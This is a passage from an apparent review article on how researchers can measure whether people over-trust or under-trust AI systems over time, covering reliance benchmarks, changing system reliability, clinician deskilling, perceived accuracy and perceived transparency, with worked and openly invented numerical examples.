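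Guo and colleagues used this split to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would have done little for these people, who needed help spotting the questions it was likely to get wrong.

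In another study they re-analysed, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also considering their judgments. The benchmark was therefore close to "always follow the AI", and the study was unlikely to detect over-reliance.

The simple rule is a coarse version of this account that considers only the kind of case, not everything the ideal decision-maker would notice. Guo and colleagues have to simplify in a similar way, because when every case is a different text, they can't estimate from the data how likely the AI is to be right on each one. Their first method assumes the ideal decision-maker knows which answer is right, which exaggerates discrimination loss. Their second method groups similar cases and uses held-out data to check that the groups aren't too small. They drew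 their main results from the first method and confirmed the conclusions with the second.

Their framework assumes that people choose one of two answers, so it doesn't fit a forecaster who averages her own estimate with the AI's. It also covers only reliance, so researchers still have to ask people what they believe about the system.

### Whether researchers must vary the system's trustworthiness

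Miller thinks that researchers have to change a system's trustworthiness, as well as measure it, and see whether trust changes too. He builds on a definition by Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. For example, a driver who believes that every app is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated if she happens to get one that is. But if researchers swapped it for an app that is right half the time, she would still say 80%, because her trust doesn't depend on the app's accuracy.

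Miller recommends a design in which each participant gets to know two systems, one of which the researchers have made worse, for example by adding random noise. The participant then chooses which system should handle a series of tasks, without seeing either system's answers. If an explanation helps people judge the systems, those who receive it should choose the better one more often.

Miller believes that such methods can't work in field studies where researchers have no control over trustworthiness, and that without this control "we are not truly measuring trust". His argument is a good one for his own concern, which is how to tell whether explanations improve trust, but it is too strict for detecting over-trust. If a driver believes that her app is much more accurate than tests show, she over-trusts it, whatever caused her belief. Researchers do need variation in the app's accuracy to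 find out whether she would notice if it got better or worse.

Everyday use may supply that variation. The app in the example is far better on motorways than on farm tracks, and it may change with the next software version. If the driver's estimates rise and fall with the app's measured accuracy, they are probably not right by luck. Miller includes a design of this sort by Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), who used one system and picked cases they knew it got right or wrong. Their trust score is the information a participant's answers share with the system's answers, divided by the information the participant's answers share with the correct answers. A score above 1 indicates too much trust. Miller objects that the score measures agreement, and people can agree with a system without relying on it.

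Natural variation has drawbacks, though. The cases on which a system does badly are often hard for people too. A driver may doubt the app on farm tracks because they make her nervous, without having learned anything about its record there. An update can change the app's appearance along with its accuracy, or coincide with other changes, as the Volvo updates did with new recruitment and training. The differences in accuracy may also be too small to show whether users notice them. If accuracy only moves between 91% and 93%, a driver whose estimate stays at 92% could be well informed or completely inattentive.

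If the supplier allows it, researchers can recover much of what they lose by releasing an update to a random half of the participants a few weeks before the rest. Both halves then experience the same weather and get the same weeks of practice, and differ only in the version they use. This would be a field experiment on trustworthiness, so Miller's limit applies only to studies in which researchers have no control over the system.

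### When the system changes during the study

The system's accuracy can change after researchers have measured it, and users may not notice. A laboratory at Dalhousie University in Canada has tested this with an automated aid whose reliability gradually changes. In the original experiment, reported in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people judged the dominant colour of images over 300 trials, with a recommendation from the aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

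Trust fell in both groups. In a blog post about the experiment, Dalhousie University reports that trust in the improving aid was still falling when the aid had become 100% reliable. The university suggests that people dismissed the aid early and stopped paying attention to it. They also never learned whether their answers were correct, so they had little chance of noticing the improvement.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the design with a direct measure of reliance. Their 80 participants saw images with blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49, gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted how often people switched when the aid disagreed with them, a measure close to Guo and colleagues' reliance level.

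This time trust stayed flat in both groups. Switching drifted upwards with the improving aid and downwards with the worsening one. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, although neither trend was on its own. Final accuracy also followed the aid's reliability, but that is weak evidence that people noticed the change, because someone who switches equally often throughout will get more answers right as the advice improves. Holland and colleagues suspect that answering first altered how people saw the advice, which is a reason to measure unaided accuracy on separate occasions.

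Lack of feedback doesn't fully explain these results. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told another 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Those who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout. The reported test appears to treat each person's ratings in different blocks as independent, which would make this difference look more certain than it is. It is still striking that trust in both groups showed no visible change as the aid's reliability changed, despite 300 rounds of feedback.

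The participants were paid online volunteers judging coloured squares. They rated their trust on a scale from disagree to agree, so the experiments can't show by how much anyone over-trusted or under-trusted the aid. But they show how an outdated benchmark would mislead. The aid was 75% reliable for both groups when averaged over all 300 trials. By the last 50 trials, it was perfect for one group and no better than chance for the other, so trust based on that average would have been too low in the first group and too high in the second.

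Researchers running a long study should record which version of the system each participant is using and measure accuracy again after every update. They should keep some test cases the same so that they can compare versions, and include some recent ones because the cases people bring to a system can change even when the software doesn't.

### When users lose skill

Unaided accuracy can change too. If people get worse at a task because a system usually does it for them, then under the reliance rule they should rely on the system more, even though it hasn't improved.

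The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for marking suspicious growths, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the change. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

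| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, aided | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection with the AI was about 3 points higher than when doctors worked alone in the same months, but about 3 points lower than when the same doctors worked before the AI arrived. Whether the AI seems worth using therefore depends on which unaided rate is the benchmark, and neither 3-point difference is statistically reliable. The detection rate is also only a stand-in for accuracy, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed.

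The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took so many patients from their waiting lists that the number of procedures almost doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much doctors find. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as would happen if that rate had been partly due to luck. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were selected at random.

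Even if AI caused the fall, "loss of skill" may be the wrong name for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue against a general drift over time by saying that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months, but this is also a reason to doubt deskilling. Doctors who had grown used to the tool may instead have looked less carefully on the days without it.

A Norwegian trial found no decline in polyp detection after AI was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal.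 Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three doctors with fairly low rates did few of the later examinations, which raised the group's average.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the tool, which would also be consistent with a lapse of attention. Their result for experienced doctors is also imprecise. The lower end of its confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds direct evidence of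 deskilling only in the Polish study and treats that evidence as an early signal.

Long-term studies rarely look for such a decline. De Jong points out that they track whether people rely on AI appropriately but don't test whether people can still do the work alone. Researchers can test this by measuring users' unaided accuracy before the system arrives and at intervals afterwards, and by comparing users with similar people who never receive it. A doctor's latest unaided accuracy is the right figure for deciding whether she should follow the AI today, but researchers need her accuracy from before she started using it to judge whether she is better off for having had it.

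## Measuring perceived accuracy over time

Perceived accuracy, the share of cases a user believes the system gets right, is the easiest belief to compare with a tested benchmark. Researchers have to ask about it repeatedly because it changes with use.

### A proposal without a procedure

Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) recommend tracking perceived accuracy over time. Their paper, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, surveys about 200 papers related to AI systems that explain their outputs. In a short passage on long-term evaluation, they write that such evaluation can help designers estimate over-trust and under-trust, and they name perceived accuracy and perceived transparency as suitable measures.

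Their main reason is that users keep learning about a system as they use it. They add that researchers in a controlled study can show people a balanced set of examples, but the system's performance may vary in real use. Someone who has seen only a few cases, or a one-sided selection, may trust the system without good reason. They cite driving research by Kraus and colleagues (2019), in which trust rose steadily as long as the automation made no errors.

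This advice is sensible, but it isn't yet a method because Mohseni and colleagues don't specify when to ask users, what scale to use for the answers, or how large a mismatch must be to count as over-trust or under-trust.

The study they cite for perceived accuracy doesn't give these details either. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that learns from its user how to label passages in a transcript. After a half-hour tutorial, 74 people used two versions of the program for half an hour each, and after each version they rated how accurate they thought it was. The paper doesn't report these ratings. It is a precedent for asking users about perceived accuracy, but everything took place in one session, so it doesn't show how to track perceived accuracy over time.

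The program in the experiment learned from each participant's corrections, so its performance differed from person to person. With these corrections, the most successful version scored anywhere from 33% lower to 204% higher than a version that learned from the same people in a simpler way. The same opinion of the program could therefore be right for one participant and wrong for another. Researchers studying a system that adapts to its users need a separate benchmark for each user.

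### Asking for a percentage and computing the gap

Researchers can measure perceived accuracy by asking users to estimate how many of a system's next outputs will be good. For example, they might ask a driver, "Of the next 100 routes the app gives you in towns, how many do you expect to be good?" They repeat the question for each kind of case, in the same words and at fixed intervals. If they asked only after something had gone wrong, they would tend to record the driver's opinion when it was lowest.

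They then subtract the tested figure from her answer:

signed gap = perceived accuracy − true accuracy

A positive gap indicates over-trust and a negative gap indicates under-trust, to the extent that the driver's belief about accuracy reflects her trust. The figures below are invented and continue the example in which she makes the same number of trips on each of three kinds of road.

| Kind of road | True accuracy | Estimate at the start | Gap | Estimate in week 8 | Gap |
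| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | 95% | 76% | −19 | 90% | −5 |
| Town | 80% | 75% | −5 | 78% | −2 |
| Farm track | 50% | 74% | +24 | 70% | +20 |
| All trips | 75% | 75% | 0 | 79% | +4 |

Her estimates have improved for every kind of road. But if researchers had asked only about the app as a whole, they would have recorded a shift into over-trust, because she corrected her under-trust on motorways faster than her over-trust on farm tracks.

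The user and the researchers also have to mean the same thing by a "correct answer". Suppose the researchers count a route as good if it takes at most five minutes longer than the fastest one, while the driver counts any route with a traffic jam as bad. She will seem to under-trust the app even if she knows exactly how it performs. The question should therefore include the researchers' definition.

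Percentages are a poor measure of perceived accuracy for systems that rarely fail. If a parking aid fails once in 1,000 uses and a user expects it to fail once in 100, the gap between perceived and actual accuracy is only −0.9 percentage points, even though she expects ten times as many failures as occur. For such systems, researchers should ask users how many failures they expect in 1,000 uses and report the ratio of expected to actual failures as well as the gap.

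No single threshold suits every system. Under the reliance rule, a 3-point gap between a user's estimate and the system's true accuracy can be harmful if her unaided accuracy lies between the two, while a 10-point gap can be harmless if her unaided accuracy is far below both.

### Stated, experienced and true accuracy

A user can estimate a system's accuracy from the figure a developer or researcher gives her (stated accuracy) or from the cases she has seen (experienced accuracy). Both differ from true accuracy. Stated accuracy usually comes from a test on stored data and can mislead her if the test cases were unlike her own. Experienced accuracy can mislead her by chance alone, because it covers only the cases she saw.

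By chance, the accuracy a user experiences can differ from the system's true accuracy. If a system is right with probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases, the typical size of this difference is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a system with 90% true accuracy and 20 cases, it is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or about 6.7 percentage points. The table shows how experienced accuracy would vary among users of this system.

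| Right answers out of 20 | Experienced accuracy | Share of users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100% | 12% |
| 19 | 95% | 27% |
| 18 | 90% | 29% |
| 17 | 85% | 19% |
| 16 or fewer | 80% or less | 13% |

If every user's estimate matched the accuracy they had seen, 39% would over-trust the system, 32% would under-trust it and 29% would be right, without any of them misjudging the evidence. This sampling error shrinks slowly with experience. The standard error is still 3 points after 100 cases and 1.5 points after 400, and it may not shrink at all for a user who remembers only the last 20 cases.

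Researchers can separate bad luck from bad judgement by splitting the gap into two parts:

perceived − true = (perceived − experienced) + (experienced − true)

Suppose the app is right on 80% of town routes. In week 2 the driver has followed 20 of them, 18 were good, and she estimates 90%. By week 8 she has followed 80, 64 were good, and she still says 90%. Her gap is +10 points both times. In week 2 the whole gap comes from a lucky run, which more experience would probably correct. By week 8 her experience matches the true figure, but she has not yet lowered her estimate.

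To make this split, researchers need to record which cases each user saw and whether the system got them right. They should also ask about the past and the future separately. A user who has seen 20 correct answers out of 20 may say the system has been right 100% of the time but will be right in about 92 of the next 100 cases. Both answers are reasonable. If the researchers asked only about the past and compared her answer with a true accuracy of 90%, they would record 10 points of over-trust, even though her prediction is only about 2 points too high.

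Chance matters less for group averages. If 30 people each see 20 different cases from the 90% accurate system, the standard error of their average experienced accuracy is only about 1.2 points. This assumes that the errors they see are independent. If they all live in one town and a burst pipe closes its main road, the app will be least accurate for all of them in the same week.

### How people combine a stated figure with experience

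Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied both sources in three online experiments with about 3,800 people in total. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Halfway through the 40 cases, they saw how accurate they and the model had been.

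In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and told others nothing. Everyone saw the same answers from the model, which was right in 16 of the first 20 cases. Before the feedback screen, people told 90% or 95% generally followed the model more often than the rest, and people told nothing behaved much like those told 60% or 70%. The stated figure still affected people after the feedback, but less. It explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer before the feedback and about 1.4% afterwards.

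It is often rational to care about a model's stated accuracy even after seeing the model at work. The researchers had tested their 90% model on 500 cases. If those cases resemble the ones the participant meets, her best estimate combines 450 right out of 500 with 16 right out of 20, which gives 89.6%, barely below the stated figure. A 90% model gets 16 or fewer right out of 20 about 13% of the time, so the feedback gives her little reason to doubt the claim.

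In Yin and colleagues' second experiment, some participants saw a model get only 11 of the first 20 cases right. A model with 90% accuracy would do that badly less than once in 10,000 times, so participants who had been told it was 90% accurate had good reason to disregard that figure. They seem to have done so, since after the feedback the researchers could no longer detect a difference between them and participants who had been told 60%. The difference persisted when the model got all 20 right. In the third experiment, which compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated figure mattered even after the model performed poorly.

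These experiments measured how often people followed the model and how they rated their trust from 1 to 10. They did not collect estimates of the model's accuracy, so they can't show whether anyone thought it was more or less accurate than it was. Participants also rated both halves at the end, when the feedback could have changed how they remembered their earlier trust. A long study avoids this problem by collecting ratings as it goes along.

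The feedback screen is a bigger difference from everyday life. Participants saw the model's experienced accuracy as a percentage but never learned whether it was right in any single case. Hardly any user of a real system receives such a percentage. Ordinary users have to notice mistakes and keep some sort of count, and they may not weigh every case equally. Yin and colleagues cite experiments with a simulated production line in which failures affected trust more than successes did.

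In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that the confidence a model displays with its predictions also affects people's beliefs about its accuracy. Researchers should therefore record every accuracy figure and confidence score that users see during a study, including any introduced by an update. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand a stated accuracy, but that better understanding did not necessarily lead them to rely on the system more appropriately.

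### Explanations that change the estimate

Explanations can change perceived accuracy even when performance stays the same. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label supposedly produced by a classifier. The labels were right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% for the other half. Some students saw no explanation, while others saw highlighted areas that had supposedly led to the label. These areas were either meaningful, such as the animal's eyes and ears, or weak, such as trees in the background.

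Nourani and colleagues measured perceived accuracy in two ways. First, the students looked at 50 new, unlabeled pictures and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. The share they expected it to get right was the indirect estimate. Then they estimated its accuracy directly, from 0 to 100%. The researchers subtracted the accuracy the students had actually seen from each estimate, so a positive difference meant that a student had overestimated the classifier.

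On both measures, students who saw weak explanations gave lower estimates than those who saw none. The researchers had expected meaningful explanations to raise the estimates above those of students without explanations, but they did not. The experiment is evidence that weak explanations can cause people to underrate a system, but not that meaningful ones cause them to overrate it. With about ten students in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

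The weak explanations lowered the students' estimates even though cats and dogs are easy to tell apart and the students could see every mistake. One reason may be that the students had to rate how well each explanation accounted for the label. Those in the weak groups rated poor explanations for 40 pictures, which probably made them notice the explanations more than a user normally would.

The students' lower estimates may not have been a mistake, either. A classifier that recognises a dog by the trees behind it may fail on a dog indoors, however well it did on the first 40 pictures, so it is sensible to expect lower accuracy on new pictures than on those already seen. The classifier in the experiment was fictitious, so it had no true accuracy on new pictures to compare with the students' predictions. In a study of a real system, researchers can test whether users' doubts are justified.

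Students also tended to overestimate the accuracy of the 70% classifier and underestimate that of the 95% one. Nourani and colleagues suggest that students may have assumed nobody would test a classifier as bad as 70%, and that at 95% there is little room to guess too high. This limited room can pull down the average estimate in any study of a highly accurate system. If half the users of a 95% system say 100% and the other half say 80%, the average gap is −5 points, even though equal numbers overrate and underrate it. Researchers should report how many users fall on each side as well as the average.

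The same pattern would appear if users hardly responded to performance. A person who always estimates accuracy at 80% overestimates the 70% system by 10 points and underestimates the 95% system by 15.

The indirect measure can also misstate perceived accuracy. If a student believes the classifier is right 70% of the time but can't tell which pictures it will get wrong, her best prediction for each of the 50 pictures is "right", which makes her indirect estimate 100%. Researchers who use this method should ask for the probability that the system is right in each case and average the answers.

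Other experiments on explanations have measured trust or behaviour. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had people judge tweets with help from an offensive-language classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did. Explanations made of randomly chosen words reduced trust in the 76% classifier, while any explanation, even a faithful one, reduced trust in the 97% classifier. In a video-search task, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) found that people agreed with the system less and performed worse when given inaccurate explanations than when given accurate ones or none. Researchers running a long study could therefore mistake the effect of a change in explanations for an effect of users' experience, so they need to log such changes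 as they would model updates.

### Seven days with gig drivers

All these experiments were short. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tracked perceived accuracy day to day among people whose income was at stake. Participants drove or delivered for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash in four US cities. A tool recommended when each driver should work and estimated their earnings, based on what other drivers had earned at the same hour and weekday.

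Fifty-one drivers completed the first surveys, and 33 went on to complete seven days with the tool within a two-week period. Chen and colleagues assigned each driver to one of four designs:

- The first showed average estimates for the week and for each hour.
- The second showed daily totals instead of the weekly total.
- The third showed weekly and hourly estimates with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure as well as the average.
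- The fourth showed the same ranges with more cautious wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average.

Each evening, drivers compared their earnings with the tool's estimate. They reported earning about the same in 49% of cases, more in 23% and less in 28%. They also said how much they intended to rely on the tool the next day and rated three statements about it from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

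The researchers counted the tool as accurate in a driver's eyes whenever the driver reported earning at least as much as the tool had estimated. This measure is closer to whether the tool disappointed the driver than to what percentage of its estimates seemed correct. For example, if the tool predicted $100 and a driver thought she had made $180, the estimate counted as accurate even though it was badly wrong.

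Under that definition, perceived accuracy was associated with higher trust, but the association weakened over time. The table shows the trust scores implied by the coefficients of Chen and colleagues' model. These scores leave out the recorded difference in dollars, which the model includes separately.

| Day | Earnings seemed at least as high as the estimate | Earnings seemed lower | Difference |
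| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.71 | 3.29 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.69 | +0.06 |
| 7 | 3.78 | 4.09 | −0.31 |

Drivers gave clearly lower scores after a disappointing first day, but by the middle of the week a disappointing day made almost no difference. They may have learned that one bad day is weak evidence about an estimate of average earnings. The drivers who minded most may also have already left, which would raise the average score of the rest. On day 7, disappointment was associated with higher scores, probably because the model fits straight lines to data from few people.

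Perceived accuracy also predicted reliance. Among drivers with the same trust score, those who felt they had earned at least the estimate were about 21 percentage points more likely to maintain or increase their reliance the next day. The trust score itself did not significantly predict reliance. This gives some support for asking people how accurate they think a system is, since a general trust score can miss what matters for their next decision. But the researchers also counted drivers who did not complete the next day's survey as relying less, so the measure reflects loss of interest in the study as well as in the tool.

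The four designs produced a more confusing picture. The daily figures here are estimates from the researchers' models, which hold other factors fixed.

| Design | Trust before use (1–5) | Daily trust (1–5) | Daily reliance (0–1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly estimate | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily estimates | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Ranges, cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

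Ranges raised trust before drivers had used the tool, although Chen and colleagues had predicted the opposite. By the end of the week, trust did not differ significantly between the designs. Drivers with daily estimates or cautious wording had the lowest daily trust, but they relied on the tool more than those with the plain weekly estimate. The researchers attribute the higher reliance largely to fewer of these drivers dropping out. With about 13 drivers per design and six comparisons for each outcome, some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

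The study also can't show that perceived accuracy caused trust, because it didn't assign drivers to good and bad days. A driver may feel better about everything, including the tool, after a profitable evening. All the participants used an app for tracking gig work, so they may have watched their earnings more closely than most drivers do. The study lasted only a week, although that was long enough to show how quickly the first day's impression can weaken.

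In interviews with seven of the drivers, two who had seen ranges thought the pessimistic figures were too low and found it hard to believe that another driver could earn so little. The figures came from the 10th percentile of past earnings, so one driver in ten had earned that amount or less. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain about 80% of results, which suggests a better question for such tools: "On how many of the next ten days will your earnings fall within the range?" Comparing the answer with the driver's earnings records would give researchers a signed gap, which the daily survey couldn't provide.

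### When users never learn whether the system was right

Gig drivers at least find out what they earned, but many users of other systems never learn whether the system was right, or learn it only in some cases. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may never learn the correct diagnosis, and a driver who follows a slow route rarely finds out how long the alternative would have taken.

Partial feedback can bias even a careful observer. Suppose a tool advises a bank on 100 loan applications. It recommends approving 80, of which 76 are repaid, and rejecting 20, of which 10 would have been repaid. The loan officer follows all of its advice. He sees that it was right in 76 of 80 approvals, or 95%, but never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The tool's accuracy over all 100 cases is 86%. If he takes 95% as its overall accuracy, he over-trusts it by 9 points, and seeing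 thousands more applications won't correct the error.

Users who check only the answers they doubt can underestimate a system's accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a user looks up only the 12 answers that seem odd to her. If 6 of those are wrong, she will have found errors in half of the answers she checked, and she will under-trust the assistant if she forgets that she picked the most doubtful ones. If she instead checks nothing and notices only the 3 most obvious mistakes, the assistant will seem to be right 97% of the time.

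Researchers can estimate how accurate the system has been for each user by grading a random sample of the outputs that user received, which also captures mistakes the user didn't notice. They should also ask users how many outputs they checked, how they chose them and how many they found to be wrong. Users who have no idea how accurate the system is should be able to say so or give a wide range. Otherwise researchers may mistake a guess of 50% for severe under-trust.

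A user's estimate of a system's accuracy that stays the same for weeks means little if she has learned nothing that could change it. She may have copied it from the developer's advertising.

Telling such users the correct answers changes the belief that the researchers want to measure. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who saw the correct answers soon learned whether to follow the chatbot, while the others did not. Researchers who want to know how people judge a system in ordinary use should therefore withhold this feedback until they have collected the last estimate. To also test whether feedback would correct those estimates, they can give it to a random half of the participants for the final weeks and compare the two halves.

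## Measuring perceived transparency and real understanding over time

A user can know how often a system is right and still misjudge which outputs to doubt. Perceived transparency, the other measure that Mohseni and colleagues recommend tracking, is how well users feel they can see how the system reaches its output. Tested understanding is how well they can predict what the system will do and where it will fail. Researchers need to measure both, because users can feel that a system has become clearer to them without getting better at predicting its behavior.

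For example, a navigation app might show "fastest route, based on live traffic" under each suggestion. The driver finds this clear and feels she knows how the app works. But most of its bad routes come from an out-of-date map, which the message doesn't mention, so she is no better at telling a bad route from a good one.

### Why a false sense of understanding is a warning

A false sense of understanding does harm when the driver uses it to decide which routes to check. Suppose the app gets 30 of 40 routes right, and she knows this. She has time to check only the ten that look riskiest to her, and she expects eight of them to be bad. That would leave two bad routes among the other 30, so she expects 93% of those to be good. If only five of her picks are bad, five bad routes remain, and 83% of the unchecked routes are good. She over-trusts the unchecked routes by 10 percentage points, even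 though she knows the app's overall accuracy.

Feeling that she understands the app may also raise her estimate of its overall accuracy.

The warning can be a false alarm. If the app got 39 of 40 routes right, the driver could misjudge its accuracy on the unchecked ones by about 3 percentage points at most, however badly she chose which routes to check. A driver who checks every route is also not harmed by misjudging which ones are risky.

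### What the cited Facebook survey measured

Mohseni and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Rader and Gray as their source for perceived transparency. Rader and Gray asked about 500 Facebook users whether they thought the News Feed, the stream of posts that Facebook selects for each user, showed them everything their friends posted. They then sorted the free-text answers by the beliefs expressed in them.

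According to *Algorithmic Distortion of Informational Landscapes* (2019), about 80% of the users recognised signs that Facebook was selecting posts, often because they noticed missing posts. About 45% speculated about how the algorithm worked, 25% assumed that friends controlled who saw their posts, and 20% had no idea. These figures total far more than 100%, so some users must have expressed several beliefs.

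Rader and Gray studied what people believed about the system. They didn't ask users to rate its transparency or test whether they could predict which posts it would hide, and a single survey can't show how perceived transparency or the ability to predict changes over time. Still, their results show why researchers need to test users' predictions. A user who is sure that a friend hid a post from her may feel she has a complete explanation, but that belief will mislead her about which posts she will miss.

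Mohseni and colleagues also discuss a later experiment that comes closer to what a long-term study needs. Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) compared several ways of explaining a news feed and measured both how correct users' beliefs were and how aware users were of the algorithm. All the explanations made users more aware of how the system behaved.

### Two measures at each wave

Researchers can measure perceived transparency with existing questionnaires. The Trust Of Automated Systems Test has separate items for how well people feel they understand a system and how well they think it performs. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used four of the test's items on understanding, rated from 1 to 7. *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks* (Schrills, 2025) developed a scale for how aware users feel of a system's information processing,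 and studied that experience among people who use automated insulin delivery.

Tested understanding needs a task with right and wrong answers. Mohseni and colleagues list predicting a model's output and predicting its failures as separate methods from rating one's understanding. A long-term study could combine all three at each wave, meaning each round of measurement:

1. The user rates how well she feels able to see how the system works.
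2. She looks at 40 new cases without the system's output and predicts what the output will be.
3. She picks the ten cases that she thinks the system is most likely to get wrong.
4. She estimates how many of her ten picks the system will in fact get wrong.

The researchers run the system on the same cases, which they chose so that it makes ten mistakes. Someone who picks at random will find 2.5 of them on average and has about a one in twenty chance of finding five or more. The app in the earlier example gets half of farm-track routes wrong, so a driver who knows only that farm tracks are the worst will pick ten of those and find about five mistakes. To find more, she has to know something about which farm-track routes the app gets wrong.

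All users should mark the same number of cases. If they could mark as many as they liked, someone who marked none would judge 30 of the 40 cases correctly without knowing anything about where the system fails.

Asking users to predict the output has a similar weakness. A driver who knows the area well enough to always name the best route will match the app on the 30 routes it gets right, even if she has never used it. Researchers should therefore score predictions separately for the ten routes the app gets wrong. They can also give the test to people who have never used the system, to find out how much people can guess from knowledge of the task.

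Each wave needs new cases of similar difficulty. If some participants get in week 1 the set that others get in week 8, researchers won't mistake an easier set for learning. As with estimates of accuracy, they should withhold the correct answers until after the last wave. After an update, they need to run the new version on the test cases before scoring anyone. Users can predict whether a chatbot will answer correctly or give a reference that exists, though not its exact wording.

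A low score doesn't necessarily mean that users were careless. Mohseni and colleagues describe a game by Bansal and colleagues (2019) that paid players according to their performance. Players still became worse at predicting the model's failures as the data and the model became more complicated.

The estimate in step 4 is useful because a rating of 6 out of 7 can't be compared directly with five mistakes found. These invented averages for a group of drivers show how the measures could drift apart:

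| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived transparency (1–7) | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Mistakes drivers expect among their ten picks | 4.0 | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Mistakes among their ten picks | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Gap | +0.1 | +1.1 | +2.7 |

By week 4 these drivers have learned that farm tracks are the problem. They learn almost nothing after that, but feel they are still learning. Here too, luck affects group averages less than it affects one driver's score.

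### Reading the four combinations

| Perceived transparency | Tested understanding | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | The user's sense of understanding is justified. |
| High | Low | She thinks she can tell which outputs will fail but can't, so she probably over-trusts the ones she doesn't check. |
| Low | High | She has learned where the system fails without feeling that she sees how it works. |
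| Low | Low | She doesn't know where it fails and is aware of that. |

Researchers can't tell from these combinations alone whether a user trusts the system too much overall. Someone who is high on both measures may know which routes are risky but think the app fails on half of them when it actually fails on a tenth. Researchers have to read the table together with perceived accuracy.

A user with low perceived transparency and high tested understanding may under-trust the system where it is reliable, because she is uneasy about not being able to see how it works. Her knowledge may also not carry over to new situations. If she knows that the app fails on farm tracks but not that the map is old, she won't expect it to fail on a new housing estate.

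When perceived transparency and real understanding are both low, sensible behaviour depends on the system. If a chatbot is right 98 times in 100, a user might accept every answer to a trivial question and check every answer to a serious one. That may look inconsistent in a log, but it is reasonable when she can't foresee the chatbot's mistakes.

The cutoff between high and low understanding should come from the test itself, for example from the scores of people who pick answers at random or of people who have never used the system. If researchers split participants at the median, half will count as having high understanding even when nobody does much better than chance.

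### When less information makes a system seem cleverer

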